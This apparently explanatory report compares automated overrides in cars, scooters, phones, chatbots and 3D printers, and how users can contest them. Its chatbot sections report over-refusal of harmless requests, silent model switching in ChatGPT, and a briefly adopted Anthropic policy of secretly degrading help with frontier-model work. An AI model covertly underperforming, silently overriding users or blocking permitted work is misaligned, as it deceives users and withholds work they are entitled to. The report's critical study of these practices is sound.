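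Volvo justified its cap on safety grounds, but manufacturers have had other motives. Olivier François, the head of Fiat, said he would "happily" limit the brand's cars to 73 mph (about 118 km/h) to avoid installing expensive safety equipment, according to GB News' *Major car brand considers launching '73mph maximum speed limit' in new vehicles*. This is a reasonable trade for a small city car if the equipment matters mainly at high speed, but a poor one if it would also protect a pedestrian at 40 km/h.

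German manufacturers have long limited many of their fast cars to 250 km/h, but some let buyers refuse that cap by paying for a higher one when they order the car. The cap doesn't seem to be much of a safety measure, since a driver who has paid is no safer at 280 km/h than one who hasn't.

A speed cap that comes with the car is a term of sale, and anyone who dislikes it can buy another make. That makes it much easier to defend a cap that drivers can't refuse on the road, provided buyers know about it and have alternatives. The same defence would not cover a cap added later by a software update. Owners of the Pixel 6a were in roughly that position when Google limited their phones' batteries. A manufacturer could still justify such an update by the danger to other people, but it could not claim that the owner had agreed to it.

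### Slow zones for rental scooters

Rental scooters have limits that depend on where they are. In 2021, Paris had operators cap about 15,000 scooters at 10 km/h in some 700 areas with many pedestrians, compared with 20 km/h elsewhere. The scooter found its position by satellite and slowed down on entering a zone, whatever the rider did with the throttle. (Paris ended scooter rental altogether in 2023, after a referendum.)

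Here the limit is justified by the place, so it applies even to riders who have done nothing wrong, and it ends when they leave. Nearly all of the benefit goes to people on foot, so it would make little sense to let riders waive the limit. Riders also give up very little. Crossing a 300-metre zone takes 108 seconds at 10 km/h and 54 at 20 km/h, and a rider who objects to the limit can get off and walk.

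The cap is least reliable at the edge of a zone, because satellite positions are often several metres out, and further among tall buildings. A scooter on a road beside a pedestrian square may therefore slow down in front of a van. The rider can't refuse and may not know why the scooter is slowing, because the edge is marked on a map in an app and not by a sign in the street. An operator can reduce the danger by slowing the scooter gradually, drawing the zones well back from busy roads, and showing on the handlebars that a zone has begun. It could also let the scooter keep its normal speed when its position is uncertain. A few riders would then go too fast past pedestrians, but at 20 km/h that is probably less dangerous than losing half their speed in traffic.

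## Content filters on phones, chatbots and printers

A rental scooter can slow down automatically based on its position alone. A content filter has to identify what a picture shows, or predict what somebody could do with an answer, usually with little information about the person asking.

### How a filter decides

The simplest filters compare material with a list of forbidden words or files. Most newer ones use a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely an item is to belong to a forbidden category. If the score exceeds a threshold, the product acts.

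A filter can check what the user submits, what the product is about to return, or both. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists prompts, uploads and the chatbot's replies among what its automated tools examine. The classifiers in Anthropic's chatbot Claude also read files, web results and stored memories. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains.

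Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company decides which biology questions its Claude Fable 5 model may answer. Staff write rules, produce training examples from them, and use the examples to train a smaller model, a classifier, that monitors the main one. The classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, requests that could serve either medicine or weapons, and a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. The reasoning is the same as for a car that brakes at a 1% probability of danger, except that the harm to be prevented is far larger.

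Google warns in its documentation for Gemini developers that the adjustable filters block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. A filter with one threshold for everything would therefore block an obvious insult but allow an ambiguous question about explosives, even though the explosives could do far more harm. Google lets developers set separate thresholds for several categories, but this helps only if they choose those thresholds well.

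A chatbot can also decline a request by itself, because its developers trained it to. Engineers call both outcomes refusals, but in this report "refusal" still means an act by the user, and "block" and "decline" describe what the product does.

| What the product does | What the user gets | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | No answer, or an error message | Usually, but often not why |
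| Blurs | A covered picture | Yes |
| Answers partly | A reply without the dangerous details | Only if the reply mentions the gap |
| Hands the request to another model | A reply from a model the user didn't choose | With a label, or sometimes from the style |
| Rewrites the request | A reply to a slightly different question | Rarely |
| Weakens the model | A worse reply | Almost never |

Someone reading a chatbot's answer has no unfiltered copy to compare it with, so the last four overrides in the table are visible only if the company reveals them.

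### Apple's blur and Britain's planned block

Apple's Communication Safety is an example of a visible filter. When a child receives or tries to send a picture that appears to contain nudity, the phone blurs it and displays a warning. The child can message a trusted adult, leave the conversation, block the sender or go on. If they choose to go on, they must confirm the choice. The feature is on by default for under-18s. Apple says the analysis happens on the device, so the company doesn't receive the picture or learn that the phone flagged it.

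This protection is soft for teenagers but hard for children under 13 whose parents have set a passcode, because the child then needs the passcode to view the picture. The age limits vary by country. With the 2026 software, a parent who has entered the passcode can uncover part of the picture with a slider before deciding. Adults can turn on a similar filter for themselves, and Apple lets them tap "Show" to see the picture.

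Under this design, a teenager whose beach photograph is blurred by mistake loses only a few seconds, so Apple can reasonably blur images on fairly weak evidence.

The choice to dismiss a warning works less well when a child is sending a picture under pressure. Someone who is being blackmailed will tap through every warning, which does not show that they accept the risk or that the filter made a mistake. The British government relies on figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child abuse. The charity's service for young people received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. The charity also found that 91% of reports of online child sexual abuse in 2024 included material that children had made themselves.

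In June 2026 the UK government gave Apple and Google three months to propose stronger protection on phones and tablets. Lisa Nandy, the minister responsible, later told Parliament that the companies had made progress on "blocking – not blurring", but not enough, and promised legislation (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, 2026). The next day, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport set out the principles in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). Devices must prevent anyone under 18 from taking, viewing or sending nude images, whether in the camera, the phone's own apps or other companies' apps. The filter must be on by default, and only adults who have proved their age may remove it. The government will reconsider legislating if the companies solve the problem themselves.

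No classifier can make this impossible, because any threshold lets some nude images through and blocks some harmless ones. A ban on tapping through also makes each mistake more serious. For example, a 16-year-old might want to photograph a rash for a doctor. The filter may correctly detect nudity and still be wrong about the danger, like the car that correctly detected a crossing gate. An exception for medical services would deal with some of these cases. The strict rule seems easier to defend for sending than for taking or viewing, because a sent picture is the one a blackmailer can use.

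Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, reports that child safety groups support the plan and privacy experts warn of scanning. Apple now analyzes images on the device, which addresses the fear that the company will see people's pictures. People may still fear that once every camera has a compulsory detector, the government will require it to detect other things.

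### When ChatGPT changes the model

OpenAI began testing a different kind of override in September 2025. When a ChatGPT conversation became sensitive or emotional, a router could send the next message to a model that OpenAI considered more careful, even if the user had selected another. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would identify the active model "when asked".

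The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it became obvious ChatGPT had switched models only when users asked, which meant they had to suspect a switch first. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one user who complained of "silent overrides" and a model menu that had become "basically UI theater". Many of those complaining paid for the service, partly to choose their model, and could not disable the routing.

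OpenAI later added a note under some replies with the name of the model that wrote them. *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, includes the company's explanation that it routes some sensitive conversations to models that handle them "with extra care". In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user still complains that the switch happened during artistic and emotionally intense writing and made the replies less spontaneous. A couple of forum threads are weak evidence about ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, but one would expect such complaints when a hidden override becomes visible, since people can then see its mistakes and start asking for a way to refuse it.

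OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says the router was meant for moments such as acute distress, which is a serious reason to have one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, an updated model gave 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. That is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't measure how often the router correctly distinguishes a person in despair from a novelist writing about one.

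The router mostly protects the user, so on the waiver principle an adult should be able to turn it off. But someone in acute distress is poorly placed to waive protection. A setting chosen in advance, when the person is calm, would be better evidence of what they want, though still not perfect. OpenAI already offers a setting of this kind for a different filter. According to its *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, users can turn that filter on or off unless protections for teenagers, a parent or an employer control it.

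### What a blocked user is told now

The notices have become much better since then. In mid-2026 OpenAI introduced extra checks on some questions about biology and cybersecurity, first in its coding tool Codex and for developers, then in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that during the check, the user sees "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time". If the answer passes, it continues. If it fails, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

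The user may also get a button to retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI made this kind of change without asking in 2025. It now asks first, and promises that this control will never switch models silently.

The notice is less informative about the cause. If an account has made many recent requests that OpenAI's systems consider risky, all its requests can get extra checks, including those unrelated to biology or hacking. The help article explains this, but the notice doesn't show whether the current question or earlier ones triggered the checks. OpenAI goes further with the more capable GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training the model to decline a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question, and OpenAI doesn't say in the overview whether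 it tells users they have been flagged.

Astra can also act on a computer for its user, and OpenAI has added a step here that resembles a soft protection. When a safeguard flags an action Astra is about to take, ChatGPT asks the user to review it before continuing, according to the news site Notebookcheck. For developers who call the model from their own programs, a flagged task stops instead, presumably because there may be nobody to ask.

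In Claude, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 or 5.1, a less capable model usually answers instead. A notice explains every switch, and a label on the reply names the model that answered. Unlike ChatGPT's routing in 2025, the switch lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users cannot refuse the block, but they can avoid the substitute by turning off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation so that they can reword the request or choose another model.

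Some requests are blocked outright instead of being switched to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company does this with attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to copy the model. Blocking these attempts protects Anthropic's business at least as much as anyone's safety.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude writes anything. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and only in the categories where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes. Even so, a few honest users will pay for answers they were wrongly denied. Refunding users whose complaints succeed would fix this without helping attackers much.

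When a safety filter in Gemini blocks a request, the developer receives a code showing this, with ratings by category. Someone using an app built on Gemini sees only what its developer decides to pass on.

### How often filters block harmless requests

Two of the clearest measurements of how often chatbot filters block user traffic come from Anthropic's researchers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model blocked an extra 0.38 percentage points of real user traffic after classifiers were added to stop it from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.05% for an improved system. A person who sends 20 ordinary messages a day would see one extra block about every 13 days with the first system and one block every 100 days with the second.

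The average rate at which a chatbot's safeguards act includes many emails and spreadsheets that no safeguard would mistake for something dangerous. People whose work resembles what the safeguards target are blocked far more often. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that its safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it had deliberately set them to block almost all biology questions. This let the company release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier.

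In August 2026 Anthropic replaced its biology classifier, and in the company's tests the new one sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Unless the new classifier misses many more dangerous requests, which Anthropic checked for, at least 85 of every 100 earlier blocks had stopped requests the company is now willing to answer. Many were everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Very few overrides in cars could stay in use with an error rate that high, but a patient who asks about a blood test and gets a good answer from a slightly weaker model has lost little.

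It is hard to make a chatbot decline harmful requests without also declining harmless ones. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) created 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They found that models that declined more truly harmful prompts generally declined more harmless ones too. This happens when developers only move the threshold for refusing. Making a model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones can reduce both kinds of error, as better sensors do in a car. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor while declining fewer harmless ones, though its overview gives no figures.

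A model that rarely refuses harmless requests can also handle harmful ones less well. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely declined harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It would be misleading for a company to advertise only the low refusal rate.

### Ways of declining

Most experiments on how people react to refusals ask participants to rate written replies. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared several styles of refusal in *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"*. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful. They generally liked replies that steered them towards something the chatbot could do.

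In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. Partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information but no details that someone could act on, was the best way to withhold information. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The asker's motive made almost no difference to the ratings. The models they examined rarely answered this way by default.

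OpenAI has since moved towards partial answers. The *GPT-5 System Card* introduces "safe-completions", a form of training that aims for a safe reply where older models would have declined. For example, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, ChatGPT can discuss the history or prevention of an attack and leave out operational instructions.

These ratings measure whether people like a reply, not whether they understand what it lacks. Readers may prefer a partial answer because they haven't noticed it is partial, much as the people steering a dot felt more in control when the computer ignored some of their key presses. This probably doesn't harm a historian, but a laboratory technician who mistakes a general outline of a procedure for the whole of it could get hurt. A better experiment would ask participants to use the reply or to say what is missing from it. In the meantime,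 if the chatbot told people in one sentence that it had left out some details, that would remove most of the danger and should annoy them much less than a flat refusal.

### The case for hiding a filter

Anthropic tried the opposite approach, an invisible safeguard, for about a day. One paragraph in the 319-page system card for Fable 5, the document in which the company reports its tests and safeguards, disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with building frontier language models, the most advanced kind. The methods included modifying the user's request and adjusting the model's internal workings, and they would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

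*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a backlash began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". The next day, 10 June 2026, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these overrides visible, using the same switch to a weaker model as it did for biology and hacking.

Anthropic's original reasoning is still worth considering. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing, while an invisible one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company added that visibility would mean more false positives while it improved the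 classifiers.

When a filter notifies users of a block, those who mean harm learn that their attempt has failed, and a precise explanation shows them what to change. The company then has to widen the filter's safety margin, which blocks more users who mean no harm.

A hidden override does much more harm each time it is wrong. Suppose an honest engineer loses ten minutes finding another tool after a visible block, but loses two working days, or 960 minutes, before finding the flaw in a secretly weakened answer. The hidden filter is then better for honest users only if it makes fewer than one mistake for every 96 that the visible filter makes. If somebody builds a medical device based on the weakened answer, no realistic reduction in mistakes would make up for the potential harm.

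The small share of traffic is only limited reassurance, because the override would have applied to a much larger share of the affected organisations' requests. If those organisations made up 0.1% of traffic, it would have applied to 30% of their requests; if they made up 1%, it would have applied to 3%. Everyone else would also have had some reason to wonder whether a poor answer was an ordinary error or deliberate, much as iPhone owners did when their phones slowed down.

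Concealment also seems likely to fool the wrong people, because a well-funded laboratory will test the code it gets and compare it with other models' work, while a student or small company is more likely to trust the code. Anthropic used visible safeguards for biology and hacking, where a mistake could be catastrophic, so it evidently didn't think secrecy was essential to safety. By its own account, secrecy let it release the model sooner.

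A company can reasonably keep its exact rules secret while telling users when it has applied them. Honest users mostly need to know that the filter acted and roughly which subject triggered it. They can then distrust the answer, try another tool or apply for special access. The score and the phrase that triggered the filter would be much more useful to someone with bad intentions than to them. Anthropic now does roughly this for developers, who can see which classifier blocked a request, according to its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

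### Printers and gun parts

3D printers had never had content filters, but in 2026 lawmakers in New York, Washington State and California proposed requiring printers sold in their states to detect and block designs for guns and gun parts. New York's version, part of Governor Kathy Hochul's budget proposal, called for a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" to check each file before printing. Washington's bill would have required a filter that even a technically skilled owner couldn't defeat, and California's would make it an offence to disable the filter.

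Filters that stop 3D printers from making gun parts have a successful precedent in the many colour copiers and image-editing programs that refuse to reproduce banknotes. But banknotes are easier to recognise, because central banks issue a small number of designs and can print marks on them for machines to detect. Gun parts carry no such marks, and new designs appear all the time.

A 3D printer also receives very little information about what it is making. The owner's computer slices a model into thin layers and sends the printer a list of movements and temperatures. The filter would have to reconstruct a shape from this list, then work out what the object is for. Phillip Torrone of Adafruit, a New York electronics company, objected that such a filter would have to recognise every possible gun component without blocking pipes, brackets and gears that look much like them. Makers of open-source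 printers also object that their customers are free to change the software that runs the machine, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that no owner may remove.

The objection about accuracy is strong, because gun parts must be a tiny fraction of what people print. If one job in 100,000 is a gun part and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops about 1,000 harmless jobs for each gun part. A filter that only recognised exact copies of known designs would wrongly block far fewer jobs but miss far more gun parts. Printers already in homes and schools would have no filter, which would reduce the benefit for many years.

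All this suggests that a hard protection is a poor fit, even though a printed gun with no serial number can kill someone as easily as any other. Printing often takes hours, so a person could review a flagged file before the machine starts. That would catch many mistakes, but the owner would have to send a private or commercially valuable design to a stranger. Checking the file on the printer itself, as Apple checks photographs on the phone, protects the design but relies on a cheap processor and leaves the owner with no person to appeal to.

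### How far the comparison with cars holds

Lack of time can excuse a silent override during a skid, but it rarely excuses a silent content filter. A chatbot can write a sentence about what it has withheld in less time than the user takes to read it, and a print job can wait until morning. Time does matter when the user is facing an emergency. For example, a parent whose child has swallowed drain cleaner may ask a question that resembles one about poisoning somebody. Preferably, the filter should not block that question, but if it does, it should give the number of a poison centre.

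Automatic braking also relies on better evidence of danger than a chatbot's filter does. A radar can measure the distance to a lorry, and a collision is dangerous whatever the driver intends. The danger in a question about a virus depends almost entirely on what the person does with the answer. A nurse and a poisoner can type the same question, and either can press "continue anyway", so the button reveals little about who is asking. It suits a blurred picture, where an adult accepts a risk only to themselves. For dangerous knowledge, evidence about the person is more useful. Anthropic and OpenAI both let some security professionals and biologists apply for wider access, much as police forces can get a switch to turn off automatic braking.

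A blocked user can often go elsewhere, unlike a driver in the middle of a skid. A mistaken block therefore does less harm, but a correct one also prevents less, because people with bad intentions can go elsewhere too. This is one reason the British government wants filtering to cover every app on a child's phone. It also partly supports Anthropic's practice of handing blocked questions to a weaker model, since this withholds only the additional help the strongest model could give. Where that additional help is substantial and no rival offers it, blocking it could prevent a great deal of harm. But a blocked vaccine researcher then has nowhere else to go either, and depends on how quickly the company can check who they are.

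## How a user can contest an override afterwards

Contesting an override is the main protection against error for users who can't undo the mistake alone, such as a researcher whom a chatbot wrongly blocks, an adult whom it treats as a child, or a sober driver whose car won't start. They need somebody at the company to look at the case again. Other drivers rarely need this, because cancelling a false intervention already undoes most of the mistake. Complaining later can only help to prevent the next one.

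An appeal helps most when the override lasts a long time. If a company answers appeals within three days, a user who wins can avoid nearly all of a year-long restriction, but the answer comes too late for someone who needed to drive home that night.

### What a successful challenge needs

To contest an override, a user must learn that it happened, and there must be a record of what the product detected and did. Someone with the power to change the outcome must then review the override, and the user must get a remedy if the challenge succeeds. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a similar practical test of whether people can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense.

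*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), the best-known design proposal, reviews the literature and derives five features of contestable systems and six practices for developing them. Two of the features, explanations and interactive control, roughly match "visible" and "refusable" as used here. The others are built-in safeguards, a way to request human review, and tools that let users or outsiders scrutinise the system. One possible safeguard is a second automated system, outside the company, that checks and records every decision. If the two systems disagree, the decision goes to a person.

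Alfrink also built a prototype charging station for electric cars. It shows users a record of how fast their car charged and lets them complain if they think the speed was unfair, according to TU Delft's *Designing the sparks for a conversation*. A phone that slows its own processor could easily keep a similar record.

Researchers often assume that users mainly need an explanation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that this is seldom enough to overturn a decision. Suppose an explanation reveals that asking for a bigger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That suggests the model makes odd decisions about people like the applicant, but it doesn't prove that the model was wrong about this one. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead to a reversal:

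- The system used false information, such as a map with the wrong speed limit.
- It ignored evidence that would have settled the question, such as a passport.
- Other models, just as well supported, reach a different decision about the same person.

Users can often supply the first two themselves but would need the company's help with the third. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that knowing how uncertain the model was can help. A user whose score barely passed the threshold has a better case than one whose score was far above it.

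Freiesleben and colleagues also distinguish a decision that breaks the company's rule from one that follows the rule but is still wrong about the person. A car that brakes at a 5% chance of danger, when its threshold is 1%, has followed its rule even if the danger turns out to be a shadow. The manufacturer can reasonably admit the mistake and leave the threshold alone. But if a mistaken restriction lasts for months, the company should lift it for that user, even if the rule is a good one.

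Many people want the reviewer to be human. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework, found this demand, but also worries about the number of cases and about reviewers' fatigue, complacency and bias. I think the reviewer's authority and access to the record matter more than whether the reviewer is human, because an employee who approves hundreds of automated decisions a day without seeing what they were based on adds little.

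### Do appeals make people feel fairly treated?

User tests of appeal processes have had mixed results. For *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on contesting social media decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of their appeal designs made people feel more in control or rate the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy. Participants also objected to things that no individual appeal could fix, such as the goal of moderating content and the use of automation.

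Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that a right to contest improved ratings of how fair the procedure was. Their 267 participants read about a fictional loan process with or without explanations, human oversight and a right to contest. There was no evidence that human oversight helped. Perhaps an appeal sounds better in a description than it feels after a bad decision. Even in this study, people could give low ratings to the voice and influence an appeal would give them.

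In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who had rented out their homes how they would contest an algorithm that flagged them for illegal holiday letting. They wanted help understanding the decision, support from the organisation and from others in the same position, and clarity about who was responsible. Someone whose holiday photo disappears has less at stake, but would probably want at least to know who was responsible.

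Feeling fairly treated is a poor substitute for having the error corrected. Companies could measure corrections, and *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains what can be inferred from such figures. People who appeal aren't typical of everyone affected, so the share of appeals that succeed is a bad estimate of the overall error rate. But each reversal is an error the company has admitted, so there are at least as many errors as reversals.

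### Proving one's age to ChatGPT

OpenAI's age prediction illustrates these steps well because users can't simply dismiss it. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how their use changes over time. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics users discuss. When the company isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the restrictions.

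Since August 2026, OpenAI has put these accounts into a separate version of the chatbot (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It limits graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role play, among other things. OpenAI's head of youth and families says that for anyone the system predicts is under 18, "this becomes your default experience" (quoted in Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). An adult novelist working on a violent scene could therefore lose a useful tool because of the times of day they use the chatbot.

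| Step | What OpenAI provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An email and a prompt when a new prediction restricts an adult account; the age category in settings | The signals behind the prediction |
| Record | The current category | A score or history that the user can check |
| Review | An age check by Persona, an outside company | A stated route to a human reviewer if the check fails |
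| Remedy | Removal of the restrictions and no further age prediction | A firm deadline |

The missing record matters less here than it would elsewhere, because a passport establishes the user's age whatever the model predicted. Access to the check is a bigger problem. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. According to its current help page, verification isn't available for every account. Adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the ordinary version, but others have to see whether the option works for them. Users can send questions and objections to an email address.

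OpenAI has not published how often it mistakes adults for minors. The only public figure is for the opposite error. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. OpenAI could catch more of them by lowering its threshold, but it would then restrict more adults. If one user in ten is a minor, and the system catches 88% of minors but also flags a hypothetical 5% of adults, it would restrict 88 minors and 45 adults out of every 1,000 users. About a third of the restricted accounts would then belong to adults. OpenAI could at least publish how many restricted users later proved they were adults, which would give a minimum for the number wrongly restricted.

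Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* calls this the appeals process. It is demanding because users have to hand over sensitive data to correct someone else's mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many wrongly flagged adults resent handing over this data more than the extra click.

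Their caution is reasonable. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed a breach that may have exposed ID photos from about 70,000 users. A contractor had been using the photos to review age appeals. Deleting documents after seven days limits this risk but doesn't remove it. A better check would reveal only that the user is an adult.

### Which companies the Digital Services Act binds

The EU's Digital Services Act gives many users a right to contest decisions, but mostly on social media. When a company that hosts users' material removes or hides something, or suspends an account, because it considers the material illegal or against its terms, it must tell the user why and whether it used automation to decide. Online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, must accept free complaints for at least six months and can't decide them by automation alone. Small companies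 are largely exempt from the complaint rules.

These duties don't help a driver whose car braked for no reason, or the owner of a printer that refuses a file. They don't cover Apple's blurring either, since it happens on the phone. The complaint rules fit chatbots badly because a conversation with one is private. The duty to give reasons doesn't seem to cover age prediction, because guessing someone's age isn't the same as finding that they posted something forbidden. Even if ChatGPT's search function counted as a search engine under the Act, these duties wouldn't cover it, since they don't apply to search engines.

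People use the Act a great deal where it applies. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal complaints. That means platforms made at least nearly 50 million mistakes, though not that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. Most of the disputes are about platforms' own rules. Stieffatre, in *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*, reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms.

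Users who lose can go to an independent body. In the same six months, these bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers six platforms, none of them a chatbot, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that the centre received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Only about half were within its scope, which suggests that many people don't know where to complain.

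The review is independent, but the remedy is weak because the platform decides whether to reverse its decision after a ruling, as Appeals Centre Europe's *New EU Digital Right* explains. Platforms also control the evidence. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* reports that over three quarters of the centre's first 1,500 rulings went against the platforms, many of them by default because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. A default is a sensible penalty for withholding evidence, but it doesn't show that the platform was wrong. Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025) says platforms often stonewalled when the centre asked them to correct errors.

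### Decisions made only by a machine

EU data-protection law covers more kinds of product. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing of personal data, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Companies may still make such decisions when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

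Article 22's significance condition excludes most overrides. Blurring a photograph almost certainly doesn't meet it, and neither, probably, does putting someone in the teenage version of a chatbot, though a writer who depends on the full version might disagree. The condition would more plausibly cover a car that refused to start because it classified its driver as drunk, at least if this happened repeatedly. Article 22 is a poor fit for emergency braking because the danger depends on the road ahead and hardly on personal data.

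For age prediction, the right to have a company correct inaccurate personal data looks more useful, because it applies however small the consequences. An age category attached to an account is very likely personal data. The company can ask for proof, but the law also requires it to collect no more data than it needs, so users can argue against showing a passport when a less intrusive check would do.

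### What a car remembers

A driver who wants to show that the car braked on its own needs a record. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. American rules don't require a recorder, but any recorder fitted must store at least 15 items, including the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the driver was pressing the brake pedal. The rules have usually required five seconds of data from before the crash, with two readings a second. In 2024 NHTSA decided to extend this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second.

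If the speed drops sharply while the brake pedal is up, the car almost certainly braked by itself. But if the driver was pressing the pedal lightly and the car added force, a record of "on" or "off" can't distinguish the driver's braking from the car's. At two readings a second, an intervention lasting one second leaves only about two readings. EU law has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024, and they must store more data, including the state of the car's safety systems and how they acted, which is much better evidence of an override.

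A worse limitation for anyone contesting a false intervention is that the recorder normally saves data only if an airbag fires or the speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Braking at 1 *g*, about the hardest a car can manage on a dry road, changes the speed by only 5.3 km/h in that time (9.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.5 m/s). A car can therefore make a needless emergency stop on a motorway without the recorder saving any data, unless something hits the car.

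In the United States, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order, with exceptions for uses such as safety research. Manufacturers must make a reading tool commercially available, but it can cost thousands of dollars, so an owner would normally hire a specialist. EU rules require the data to be anonymous and make it available to national authorities for crash research, so it isn't mainly intended for drivers.

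Many manufacturers also collect more detailed logs over the internet. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has entitled users to data from their connected products that the manufacturer can readily obtain. This could help a driver prove a false intervention that caused no crash, but only if the car stored the event.

### Claiming compensation

Someone injured by an override can sue, and in the EU suing will soon become easier. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for defects they introduce in later updates. Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless.

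The most useful change is that a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets, if a claimant presents a plausible case. A passenger hurt when a car braked for a shadow could thus obtain logs that the manufacturer would otherwise withhold. If the manufacturer doesn't comply with the order, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

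But the Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes things that people use only for work. An adult restricted to the teenage version of a chatbot has suffered none of these harms, and neither has a driver who misses a flight because the car wouldn't start. Older cars also stay under the old rules, so the Directive won't apply to most cars on the road for years.

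### How a complaint becomes a recall

American drivers can report a fault to NHTSA free of charge, whether or not it caused a crash. The agency's staff look for patterns across complaints rather than ruling on each one, and may open a preliminary evaluation, followed by a fuller engineering analysis. If they find a safety defect, they press the manufacturer for a recall, though most manufacturers recall cars before the agency orders them to. Anyone can also petition the agency to investigate, and it is supposed to answer within 120 days.

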